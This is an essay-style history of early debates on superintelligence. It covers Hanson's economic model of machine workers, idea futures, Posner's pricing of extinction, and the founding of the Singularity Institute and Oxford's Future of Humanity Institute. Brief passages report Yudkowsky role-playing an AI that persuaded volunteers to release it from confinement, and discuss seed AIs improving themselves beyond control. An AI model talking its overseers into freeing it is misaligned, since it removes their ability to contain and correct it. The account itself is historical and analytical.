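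Hanson's argument about wages is hard to refute wherever copying is cheap and legal. His reassurance about peace is much weaker, because the economics he used to predict what uploads would earn couldn't tell him whether they would use their numbers against people. He compared the risk that uploads would seize people's property with the risk that short people would rise up tonight and kill the tall. Groups who live and work together rarely do such things, he wrote, because nobody knows who would be next. But his uploads would outnumber people by thousands to one, and the smallest would move and think 260 times faster.

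### The objection to a sudden takeoff

In 1998 Hanson, a postdoctoral researcher in health policy, used economics to argue against Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence might transform the world within months or even days. As editor of *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Minsky, Moravec and two well-known economists, Brad DeLong and Hal Varian. None of these five was among the thirteen who commented before the debate moved to the Extropians list, so Hanson ended up as the discussion's economist. Vinge replied to the thirteen in turn.

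His main objection was that making workers smarter raises output once, without permanently raising its growth rate. If an economy growing at 4 percent a year gets machines that make everybody 20 percent more productive, output rises by about 25 percent that year (1.04 × 1.20 = 1.248). The next year it grows by 4 percent again, unless the machines improve again. Further improvements would get harder, because engineers make the easy ones first. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but the rise had not sped up. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same pace.

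In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) complained that Vinge expected changes within a few years that most people would grant only over a billion years. Vinge replied by repeating his comparison with how human thought had outpaced natural selection. That comparison is a reason to expect faster change, but it doesn't show how much faster, which was what Hanson wanted to know.

Vinge also suggested that he might be wrong because the effectiveness of software may rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that every tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount of effectiveness. He called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". He hoped for a slow transition because it would be safer, and feared that a sudden one during an arms race might cause human extinction.

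Yudkowsky's version of the argument was more exact. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as clever as people then take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. The second takes two years of thinking, but they now think twice as fast and finish in one. The total time for an endless series of doublings is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

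Hanson replied that the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion to the number of people designing computers over the previous half century. If that number doubled next year, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation as an illustration, and that it left out improvements in the quality of thought. The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a broader version of Hanson's complaint in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the case for a takeoff rests on "undersupported growth assumptions".

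Hanson's argument was stronger against the claim that progress must explode than against the claim that it might. Machines that can do research increase the number of researchers as well as their speed, and that number could grow as quickly as factories can build hardware. He had made the same point about uploads. When he modeled it formally, he got much faster growth than his remarks to Vinge suggest.

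### A model of machine workers

Ten days after the debate closed, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the model to the list. The revised paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for how much an economy produces:

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

| Symbol | Meaning | Hanson's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Y | Output per year | |
| A | General level of technology | Grows 1 percent a year |
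| L | All labour, equal to H + U | |
| H | Labour by people | Grows 1.5 percent a year |
| U | Labour by machines clever enough to replace people | None at first |
| K | Other capital, including buildings and education | |
| M | Ordinary computers | |
| P | Price of a computer | Halves every two years |
| α, β, γ | How strongly L, K and M affect output | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 |

An α of 0.25 means that 1 percent more labour raises output by about a quarter of a percent. The three exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71 percent. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns partly to keep his estimates conservative.

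Machines can enter the equation in two places. An ordinary computer is part of M, which multiplies the value of labour, and economists call it a complement to the people who use it. A machine that can do a whole job is part of U, and it is a substitute for workers because it adds to the supply of labour. Hanson pointed out that technology had affected horses in both ways, since carriages made them more useful and cars replaced them.

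In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is αY/L. Before there are any machine workers, L is simply H, and wages rise with output per person. Investors start building machine workers when the wage covers the yearly cost of owning one. The owner gives up interest on the purchase price and also watches the machine lose value. If I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall, wages turn from rising to falling when

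αY/H = (I + d) × P

Suppose that the interest rate is 5 percent and that a machine able to do a certain job costs $100,000. A price that halves every two years is falling at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year, so owning the machine costs about $40,000 a year. While people earn less than that, nobody builds one. Once the wage and the cost meet, investors build machines instead of letting the wage go higher, and it then follows the price of the machine down. In ten years the price halves five times:

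$40,000 ÷ 2⁵ = $40,000 ÷ 32 = $1,250

An employer would pay a person no more than $1,250 a year for the same work.

Growth speeds up because labour no longer depends on the birth rate. Before machine workers appear, Hanson's figures give growth of

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year

where 1 is the growth of general technology, 1.5 is population growth and 34.7 is the rate at which computer prices fall. Afterwards, labour's exponent of 0.25 goes to the machines, whose own exponent rises to 0.27:

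(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

In the model, world output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Machine owners would collect the wages the machines earned, so people who kept a fixed share of all capital would become much richer while the pay for their own work shrank to almost nothing. The model does not include any loss of control over the machines.

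### What the result depends on

Most of this growth comes from computers getting cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the 34.7 would become zero and growth with machine workers would be 1 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3 percent a year, the same figure Hanson started with for a world without them. Wages would also stop falling. The boom therefore requires intelligent machines to keep getting cheaper as fast as computers did in the 1990s.

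In the simple model, machines also take over every job at once. Hanson therefore built a second version, in which jobs are ranked by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take them over in order, starting where people's advantage is smallest. Wages in this version are proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do. Suppose that output per person rises by 5 percent while machines take over another two in every hundred jobs. Wages rise by about 3 percent if people had been doing 90 of the hundred (1.05 × 88/90), but fall by 16 percent if they had been doing ten (1.05 × 8/10). Two centuries of automation and rising pay are therefore poor evidence that pay will keep rising.

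Hanson considered a case in which jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times greater three quarters of the way up the ranking than one quarter of the way up. If output per person grew by 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. By his wage equation, pay would fall by a quarter over that period, even though output per person would more than double.

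People might keep some jobs because customers like being served by a person. If such jobs kept human labour's exponent at 0.05, output would double every 27 months and wages would rise with it. Hanson did not consider new kinds of jobs. He also assumed that factories could produce any number of machines instantly, and that cheap work in one job could always make up, to some degree, for slow work in another. The second assumption is doubtful when jobs must be done in sequence. If machines design a drug in an hour and people still need five years to test it, the testing limits how fast medicine improves, and the testers may earn a great deal.

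Hanson tried one variation in which technology improves with experience. Moving less than one percentage point of output from human labour to computers then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving slightly more left no steady growth rate at all. He set this version aside to stay conservative. A model this sensitive is not much use for forecasting, but it does show that a small change might be enough to start an acceleration.

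Economists have since built many such models. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviewed them and found that advanced AI generally raises growth and lowers the share of income that goes to workers. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo studied an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He called work "bottleneck" if growth would stall without it and "supplementary" if it wouldn't. In his model, computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

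Restrepo agreed with Hanson that wages would settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. But in Restrepo's model, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power, so each extra unit adds the same amount of output and wages level off. In Hanson's model, investors keep adding machines until an extra one earns no more than its falling cost, which pushes wages down without limit. Workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero in both models.

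### Bets on scientific questions

Hanson's own forecasts differed so much that it was hard for an outsider to know what to believe. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he expected the economy to enter a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half. In the growth model paper, he cited another of his papers from the same year, which put the median date for a similar change at around 2025. World output in 2026 still takes decades to double, but a median date leaves an even chance that the change will come later.

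Hanson had gone back to university because of an invention, idea futures, that was meant for disagreements like this. In *Idea Futures* (1996), he dates it to the autumn of 1988 and says he later found that several people had published similar ideas before him. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities reward researchers for being popular with their colleagues rather than for being right, and he wanted researchers to bet instead.

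A bank would take $10 and issue two coupons, one worth $10 if a certain claim proves true and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. The bank risks nothing, since it will pay out on exactly one of them. People then trade the coupons. If the first sells for $3.20, that price implies a 32 percent chance that the claim is true. Anyone who thinks this is too low can buy that coupon, which pushes its price up, and will make money if they are right.

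Hanson's best example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when most geologists still called it impossible. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered small bets at odds implying a 20 percent chance that the theory was right. His critics would have had to accept that figure or bet enough money to lower it.

The market could also pay for research. In another of Hanson's stories, a foundation spends millions subsidising bets on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory spends $300,000 to measure it, quietly buys the right coupons, publishes its result and sells the coupons for a $400,000 profit. The foundation doesn't have to decide who is an expert. For a subject like advanced AI, a subsidised market would have been a cheap way to get the opinions of economists and neuroscientists who would never have joined the Extropians list. In *Idea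 Futures*, an article for the Extropians' magazine, Hanson's example questions for such a market included when AIs would compete for the reader's job.

Somebody still has to judge each claim, and judges cost money. Hanson proposed that small markets gamble for the fee. If a market holds only $10 and may spend at most a tenth of that on judging, it can't afford a judge who charges $5, but it can stake the whole $10 on a one in five chance of winning $50. If it wins, a tenth of the money covers the fee. If it loses, the coupons become worthless and no judge is needed. Because claims can take a long time to settle, Hanson also proposed holding the stakes in shares, so that bettors would earn a normal return in the meantime.

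The scheme does not work for extinction. A coupon that pays if humanity dies out is worth nothing, however likely the disaster, because nobody would be left to collect. A market could price earlier events, such as the date when a program first does a particular job, but people would have to judge for themselves how those events bear on survival.

Hanson helped run a market inside the software company Xanadu in 1990 and another on the web from 1994. From 2001 he helped design one on political events for the US Defense Department, which cancelled it in 2003 after senators objected to betting on terrorism.

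### Posner's price for the human race

A government needs to know more than the probability of a disaster to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried to work out how to make that decision in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One*, a review for economists (Parson 2007), lists the book's four risks as asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner thought all four deserved more attention and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could show how much.

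The accelerator was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider on Long Island, where physicists smashed atomic nuclei together. A few people feared that a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched and eventually the whole Earth. An article in The Harvard Crimson gave the expected toll from Posner's analysis as 600 people. With 6 billion people alive, that corresponds to a chance of one in ten million:

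6 billion × 1/10,000,000 = 600 deaths

He also put a price of $600 trillion on human extinction, according to a hostile article in Mises Daily, so the same chance costs

$600 trillion × 1/10,000,000 = $60 million

If the collider carried this risk every year for ten years, the expected cost would be about $600 million. A government could weigh that against the value of the physics research, as it would with construction costs.

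The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent had made a similar calculation by 2002. Other physicists had argued that cosmic rays have caused comparable collisions for billions of years without destroying anything they hit, and that this alone put a reassuringly small upper limit on the probability of disaster. Kent multiplied one of their limits by the world's population and got up to 120 expected deaths. He was showing that a probability that looks negligible can still mean a serious expected loss when enough lives are at stake, though he did not think the collider was dangerous.

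These calculations depend on two numbers that nobody can measure, and the price put on human lives is the more arbitrary one. The Crimson article mentions a study of the pay American workers demand for dangerous jobs, which implied a value of about $7 million per life. Applied to everyone on Earth, that comes to $42,000 trillion, seventy times Posner's figure. He argued for less partly because workers in poor countries accept danger for lower pay. But they accept it because they need the money, which is a strange reason to count their deaths as a smaller loss. Such studies also didn't ask workers to price the deaths of their children and everyone else along with their own. Including future generations, as Bostrom did, would raise the total much further.

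The probability was no better supported. The Crimson's writer asked Harvard's particle physicists about it. They agreed that Posner was wrong, and the director of their laboratory didn't believe that any accelerator posed such a risk. The collider has since run for about a quarter of a century without harming anybody. That record doesn't settle the question, because even with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the collider would have had a better than three in four chance of running this long without one.

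Mises Daily, which publishes libertarian economists, called Posner's $600 trillion figure for human extinction an unintended reductio ad absurdum of his whole method, on the grounds that some things have no price. But a government that refuses to name a price still has to decide whether to build a collider. If it treated extinction as infinitely bad, it could never accept any risk of extinction, however small, for any benefit. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre considered the opposite case, in which extinction is only finitely bad. A new collider with a one in a billion chance of killing everybody would then be worth switching on if it otherwise made every life about a billionth better. Few people would accept that bargain, which suggests that people care about more than the average result.

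Posner briefly discussed superintelligent machines, and thought they might come to care as little for people as people do for chimpanzees, but he did not include them among the four risks he priced. He could have used the same cost, $600 trillion, because his figure for human extinction did not depend on the cause. But he had no probability to go with it, since there is no natural evidence about AI comparable to the cosmic-ray collisions used to assess the risk from particle accelerators.

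Posner wanted a panel of experts to review dangerous scientific projects in public, and the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* endorsed the idea. He also proposed an international environmental agency and thought law schools should teach enough science for lawyers to follow the arguments. In a talk that Resources for the Future reported in *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he blamed the neglect of such risks partly on an "imagination cost", meaning that most people find them too weird to take seriously. A review panel suits accelerators better than AI, because physicists have to ask a government for hundreds of millions of dollars to build an accelerator, while in 2004 anybody with a computer could work on AI without asking.

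## Membership associations and the Singularity Institute's plan

The people worried about superintelligence had no official panel like the one Posner proposed, so they had to build their own organisations. Most joined associations, which held meetings and published the work of volunteers and of experts with jobs elsewhere. In January 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, published a plan for an institute that would instead hire programmers and build a superhuman mind itself.

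### Associations for people with other jobs

Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out, to prepare the public and governments for molecular nanotechnology. The institute mainly organized meetings, including technical conferences from 1989 for chemists, physicists and computer scientists, where Admiral Jeremiah and Mark Gubrud also raised their worries about war. In 2000 the institute issued safety guidelines for developers, including a rule that no artificial device should be able to copy itself in the wild.

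Foresight's regular donors, called Senior Associates, held smaller gatherings where AI was a common topic. Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his AI design in time for the May 2000 gathering, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology of the organisation he co-founded. In April 2001, when Bostrom gave his talk on existential risks, Foresight also advertised a discussion group on the singularity. That month the Foresight Institute (2001) passed on an announcement from Yudkowsky, himself a Senior Associate, that his new institute could now take tax-deductible donations.

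Bostrom and another philosopher, David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted to unite transhumanists of all political views and to make the movement more respectable to academics. The association published a declaration of principles and a long list of answers to common questions, and it took over a series of conferences called TransVision. Speakers at the 2004 conference in Toronto included the inventor of a wearable computer, a performance artist and a campaigner against ageing.

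The association's journal, first called the *Journal of Transhumanism* and later the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, mattered more for AI. In 1998 it published Hans Moravec's paper on when computers would match the brain and Hanson's on whether a singularity was imminent. In 2002 it published Bostrom's paper on existential risks. A roboticist, an economist and a philosopher could therefore reach the same readers without changing jobs. But publishing in a journal run by transhumanists probably did little for authors' standing in their own departments.

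The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder had started in 2002, tried to give outside experts a more definite task. In August 2005 it formed a task force of more than 50 volunteers to study the effects of molecular manufacturing and what governments should do about them. The journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions* began publishing the members' essays in March 2006. The contributors included engineers, philosophers, a police officer and a novelist. In one essay, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked whether AI was near a takeoff point.

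A task force like this costs very little, and it can get a police officer's view of a new technology, which engineers would not think to ask for. However, the essays were signed individually and did not add up to a joint forecast or policy. Volunteers also tend to write about what they already know, in their spare time. The associations could publish a good idea about superintelligence if a member had one, but they could not pay anyone to spend three years testing it.

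### Racing against nanotechnology

The goal of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) was to create a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly improves its own design until it exceeds human ability. Yudkowsky wanted this to happen as soon as possible. He thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out humanity, through war rather than accident, and that a superintelligence could prevent this if it arrived first.

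He set his deadline by comparing two forecasts. At the then-current rate of progress, he expected AI in about 2020, and he gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010. AI therefore had to arrive about ten years sooner, so he set a target of 2010 and said 2005 would be better.

He thought no private team could write a mind that quickly, so the work had to spread to thousands of programmers. His institute would give away a new programming language, Flare, and a framework for building AI programs, Aicore. Companies would adopt them because AI could find errors in software and make it cheaper to write. Their improvements would go back into the free versions, and the licence would stop anyone from using a patent to block this. Once the tools were good enough, a smaller project would build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers.

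Yudkowsky chose his product well, since AI that writes and corrects software has become a large business. But his argument for hurrying depended on the date of an invention that nobody has made yet. He also treated AI almost entirely as a solution. If a badly designed superintelligence is as deadly as a war fought with nanotechnology, building it ten years early, with less time to check the design, may only replace one disaster with another.

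### Four levels of funding

Yudkowsky based his plan for the institute's growth on funding rather than dates, because he expected a rich donor's arrival to depend on luck. He called his figures "guesstimates" and was unsure even how many zeros they should have.

| Stage | Money | Staff | Work and premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000–12,000 in legal costs | None, only a board of directors | Applying for grants; perhaps a small website, no office |
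| Short term | About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time programmers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore | One or two projects, with volunteers doing the rest, perhaps from home |
| Middle term | About $10 million | Teams of programmers, professional writers, at least one paid "evangelist" | Conventions, articles and papers; central offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Not specified | The seed AI, research in cognitive science, mass publicity; offices in Silicon Valley, a small nanotechnology laboratory |

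For comparison he cited Foresight, which had spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999. Although the figures are from different years, they suggest spending of about $37,000 per person, including conferences and all other expenses. Foresight's staff must have been poorly paid or partly part-time, and they ran an association rather than writing software. The comparison shows that an organisation of the second size could exist, but it is little evidence of what such an organisation could build.

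Yudkowsky did not say whether the sums in his stages were yearly. Elsewhere he estimated that two programmers needed about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, which suggests he was thinking of roughly $100,000 a year. They could begin with $30,000 and hope for grants. If there was no money at all, he knew of at least three people who might help part-time.

He expected most of the money to come from private foundations and Silicon Valley millionaires, and he preferred the millionaires. A foundation usually pays for a particular project that suits its own purposes, whereas a rich supporter may let the institute decide how to spend the money. He called money "optimable" if the institute could spend it wherever it would do the most good.

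### The part reserved for cognitive science

This distinction determined how much support other disciplines would get. Yudkowsky listed studies in cognitive science, the combined study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and others, that might help in designing an AI. But he gave many of them only "grant priority", which meant the institute would support them with foundation money and researchers that weren't available for more urgent work. He expected to fund this research in earnest only in the last stage, with at least $100 million.

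He did think highly of cognitive science. He wrote that the talent for designing a mind was more likely to be found there than in academic AI, which he thought was still "crippled" by ideas from the days of tiny computers. He praised David Marr's work on vision and Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that finds analogies. But the program he most admired was Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, and he concluded from it that a designer mainly needs the patience to write every feature the program requires. That is a programmer's ability, so he planned to recruit among programmers too.

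Yudkowsky thought his own principles were enough to start with. He hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI" and said that the plan did not rely on finding another genius. Cognitive scientists would be welcome, but the work could go ahead without them. This made sense for an institute with two employees, provided that his theory of the mind was right. Cognitive scientists were the people most likely to notice if it was wrong, and he had put off their salaries until the fourth stage.

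### "Engineering questions"

Yudkowsky described a nightmare in which the programmers finish the seed AI and tell the directors that they are ready to run it. The directors turn out to be donors who liked the sound of a singularity but never got used to the idea that it might happen. They lose their nerve, or insist on adding fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. To prevent this, he argued that the deep policy questions about the singularity "are, ultimately, engineering questions". He thought the same engineers should answer them as if the matter were less important.

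One of his reasons was that somebody who understands the AI intimately is unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal" with it. Another was that if a committee, or even a vote among believers, may decide its goals, there is no obvious reason why a government or a television commentator shouldn't. He also argued that when people gather power in one place, somebody else can seize it. He therefore wanted the institute to publish its code, accounts and salaries, and to let its staff leave with everything they needed to start again elsewhere. The engineers could then set up a rival institute if the directors interfered.

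He had a point about frightened donors. Many of Asimov's stories are about how the Three Laws go wrong, and a board that adds rules to a machine it doesn't understand is as likely to break it as to make it safe. But most of his reasons show only that political control would be clumsy or dangerous, not that engineering can answer the questions he wanted to take out of politics.

An example from the plan's own appendix helps to show the difference. Yudkowsky advised people there to choose the action with the highest expected value. He imagined one action that leads to a war fought with nanotechnology with a probability of 30 percent and to the singularity with a probability of 50 percent. For another action, the figures are 20 and 45 percent. Count the singularity as worth 1, the war as worth −*v* and any other future as worth nothing. The expected values are

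First action: 0.50 − 0.30*v*

Second action: 0.45 − 0.20*v*

The second action is better if *v* is greater than 0.5, that is, if the war is more than half as bad as the singularity is good. Engineers may be the best people to estimate the four percentages. But they can't determine *v* from their knowledge of the machine, and the people who might die in the war would have a reasonable claim to be asked.

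The right to leave is also a weak protection, because it restrains only the directors and nobody restrains the engineers. Yudkowsky admitted that the engineers might make mistakes and thought letting politicians in would be worse. But an engineer who isn't suicidal can still choose a worthless goal, a mistake Yudkowsky later called "philosophical failure" and one that programmers have no special training in spotting.

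His position makes more sense given that he expected the seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". If a superintelligence will work out for itself what is right, its makers aren't choosing values for anybody and only have to make it work. Somebody who doubts that intelligence leads to goodness has to ask who chooses the machine's values and on whose behalf, and those questions make philosophers and political scientists relevant again.

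The staff Yudkowsky foresaw included none of them, and no lawyers or economists either, although he expected AI to cause economic trouble. He feared mass unemployment and wanted to speed up teaching programs that would help people retrain. He argued that if 90 million workers can do what used to take 100 million, the country can live better, let ten million people starve, set them to work on some common quest, or invent paperwork for them, and he thought America had mostly chosen the last. Hanson, with whom he had argued on the Extropians list, had published a formal model of machines replacing workers two years earlier.

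He did foresee publicists, whose job would partly be to control who heard what. He wanted programmers and rich people in Silicon Valley to learn the whole idea, other audiences to hear milder versions, and politicians not to interfere. He insisted that writers must never lie to their readers. But he thought that if the project could finish without becoming a matter of public policy, perhaps it should. If new laws became too inconvenient, the project might have to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

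### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, whom the institute later described as internet entrepreneurs. He had got to know Brian Atkins on the Extropians list. By September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought a private team might design a seed AI with far fewer resources and so might not need an industry or any open-source code. He kept the old strategy only as a fallback. Moving away from open-source code also removed much of his protection against meddling directors, which had depended on everyone having the code.

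On its tax forms, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained what "Friendly" meant. Yudkowsky now treated the design of an AI's goals as a subject in itself, and examined how a machine's psychology was likely to differ from a person's.

His main proposal was that an AI should treat its current goals as an imperfect description of what its makers intended, and their corrections as evidence of what they intended. Such an AI would have a reason to accept correction, unlike Bostrom's system with a fixed external goal. But it would still need a sound way to work out its makers' intentions, and those intentions might be foolish.

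According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The Institute also changed its policy. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) announced that the Institute would not start a project with major potential for existential risk until somebody had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. The theory of how to make AI Friendly now had to come before the programming.

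In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky also proposed a way to settle whose values the machine should have. Under what he called "coherent extrapolated volition", the machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. The engineers would then not pick the goal themselves, but they would still have to decide whose wishes to count and what to do when they conflict, which are old problems in political philosophy.

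He continued to borrow from psychology. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) based its account of the mind on the work of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, and divided intelligence into five levels, from computer code up to deliberation. In two role-playing experiments that year, he played an AI trying to talk a volunteer into releasing it from confinement, and both volunteers let it out. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody could study how he had persuaded them, and two volunteers are too few to show how often such persuasion would work.

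### Staff and money to 2006

The Institute's early finances were closer to the plan's first stage than to its second. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the tax returns, found that the Institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and had about $32,450 left at the end of 2004. Emerson listed the donations for March and April 2004, which total about $9,160 if the monthly donors paid in both months. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 of that. The Institute was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky.

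Tyler Emerson, who specialized in non-profit management, had become executive director that March, and Michael Anissimov, a volunteer, became advocacy director in April. The team meant to build the AI had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The Institute was looking for more people with skills in software engineering and cognitive science, although its plan had put off research in cognitive science. Work on the Flare programming language had started in July 2001 and ended in 2003.

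Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil became advisers to the Institute in 2004, and the investor Peter Thiel followed in February 2006. Advisers lend their names and some of their time, but much less time than a specialist on the staff would give. Thiel also matched $100,000 of other people's donations that winter. The Institute had moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area a year earlier. *SIAI* dates the steady rise in donations, and the first proper salaries, to 2006.

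Even so, the Institute grew more slowly than planned. In 2010, the year by which Yudkowsky had hoped to finish a seed AI, it took in $914,898, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. That income was still within the second of his plan's four stages.

### The first Singularity Summit

On 13 May 2006 the Institute held the first Singularity Summit, a free one-day conference at Stanford University, in cooperation with Kurzweil and Thiel. The speakers included Bostrom, Drexler, the Stanford roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and Hofstadter, whose work Yudkowsky had praised in the plan. The Institute could not have afforded to employ Hofstadter, who was sceptical about the singularity, but it could get him to explain his doubts at the conference. Foresight had been bringing in specialists in much the same way since 1989.

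By then Yudkowsky had given up the open-source industry, the race to finish by 2010 and the belief that a superintelligence would be good of its own accord. He later dropped the word "singularity" because, he said, it had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". His distrust of politicians lasted longer. In a May 2003 email, he wrote that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that this made it dangerous.

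Twenty years later, in March 2023, he turned to governments after all, calling in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large new AI systems. He had once considered moving his own project to China to escape inconvenient laws, but he now wanted international agreements to prevent such moves.

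## The Future of Humanity Institute: a small team inside a university

In 2004 the Singularity Institute was still looking for donors to cover a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. In 2005 Bostrom found a donor who could pay for several researchers at once, and he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The institute gave a few generalists university posts and tried to spare them most of the usual duties.

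### James Martin's gift

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy when he learned from the philosopher Julian Savulescu that James Martin planned to pay for research on the future. Martin had made a fortune in information technology and written more than a hundred books, including one on how computers would change the world. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office. Ough repeats a story that Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013.

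Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. According to Times Higher Education's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* (2005), the gift would provide £3 million a year for a new school where scholars would have time to think about the coming century. Bostrom's institute was one of several in the school, and its share was enough to employ a few people for three years. Sandberg, one of the institute's first researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which puts the school's original grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year.

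Sandberg found it surprising that the Institute ever started. Academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and in 2005 the Institute had none of these. A research council can send a proposal about supernovae to astronomers, but it would have struggled to find reviewers for one about everything that might end humanity. Martin needed no reviewers because he was spending his own money, and he already thought of the twenty-first century as a "make or break century".

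### The design

The Future of Humanity Institute said on its first web page that it would look for "high-leverage points", where a moderate investment could bring enormous benefits. In April 2006 Bostrom described the research agenda as "opportunistic". The staff would choose questions they could analyse and whose answers would most help humanity navigate its future.

Bostrom had weighted stakes by their probability in the same way when he argued for reducing existential risk. Researchers who choose projects this way will prefer a small chance of a very valuable answer to an even chance of a minor one, so they will often fail. A university department that judges people by their publications would push them towards safer questions, and an outsider who sees a failed project can't easily tell whether it was worth trying.

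Sandberg compares the Institute to a greenhouse where researchers were meant to take a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract other people to it and then move on. This was a sensible answer to the worry that a generalist can't know enough about any one field. Bostrom's staff would not need specialist knowledge for long if specialists took over once there was something definite to study.

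Bostrom told Ough that he was looking for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work where there was no clear method. Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians list, started in January 2006, after finishing a doctorate in computational neuroscience and then an exhibition project about the brain. According to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki chronology, Rebecca Roache joined that year to study the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. Rafaela Hillerbrand, who worked on decisions under risk, and Nicholas Shackel, who worked on theoretical ethics, followed in December. The Institute's economist, Robin Hanson, was an unpaid associate.

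The researchers worked in small offices in Littlegate House, which they shared with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The Centre, founded in 2003, was a natural ally because its philosophers agreed that practical ethics could cover global policy and future generations as well as decisions about patients' care.

Nobody at the Institute had to teach. In return, researchers accepted contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that it is almost impossible to dismiss people at Oxford, so short contracts allowed Bostrom to take a chance on someone unusual. About 30 percent of his hires received an offer to stay. Sandberg thinks these terms selected for people who loved the work, but they must also have put off established specialists, who would have had to leave permanent jobs.

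### What the early team produced

In its first years the Institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Their first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. They worked with the Uehiro Centre on the ethics of cognitive enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or attention. Sandberg admits that they saw the project partly as cover, which let them deliver what the grant required and spend the rest of their time on the questions that really interested them.

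Some of this work was good philosophy. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, published the "reversal test". Under this test, people who object to making humans more intelligent must also say whether it would be better to make them less intelligent. Anyone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is best, or admit to a bias towards the status quo.

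Between November 2005 and July 2007 the Institute counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, with another 32 papers in preparation. That is about one paper, article or chapter a month for each of the four salaried people, so the total probably includes work by associates and by colleagues whose main interests were elsewhere. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* also lists a book of essays on Wittgenstein, published in August 2007 and co-edited by Guy Kahane, then at the Institute.

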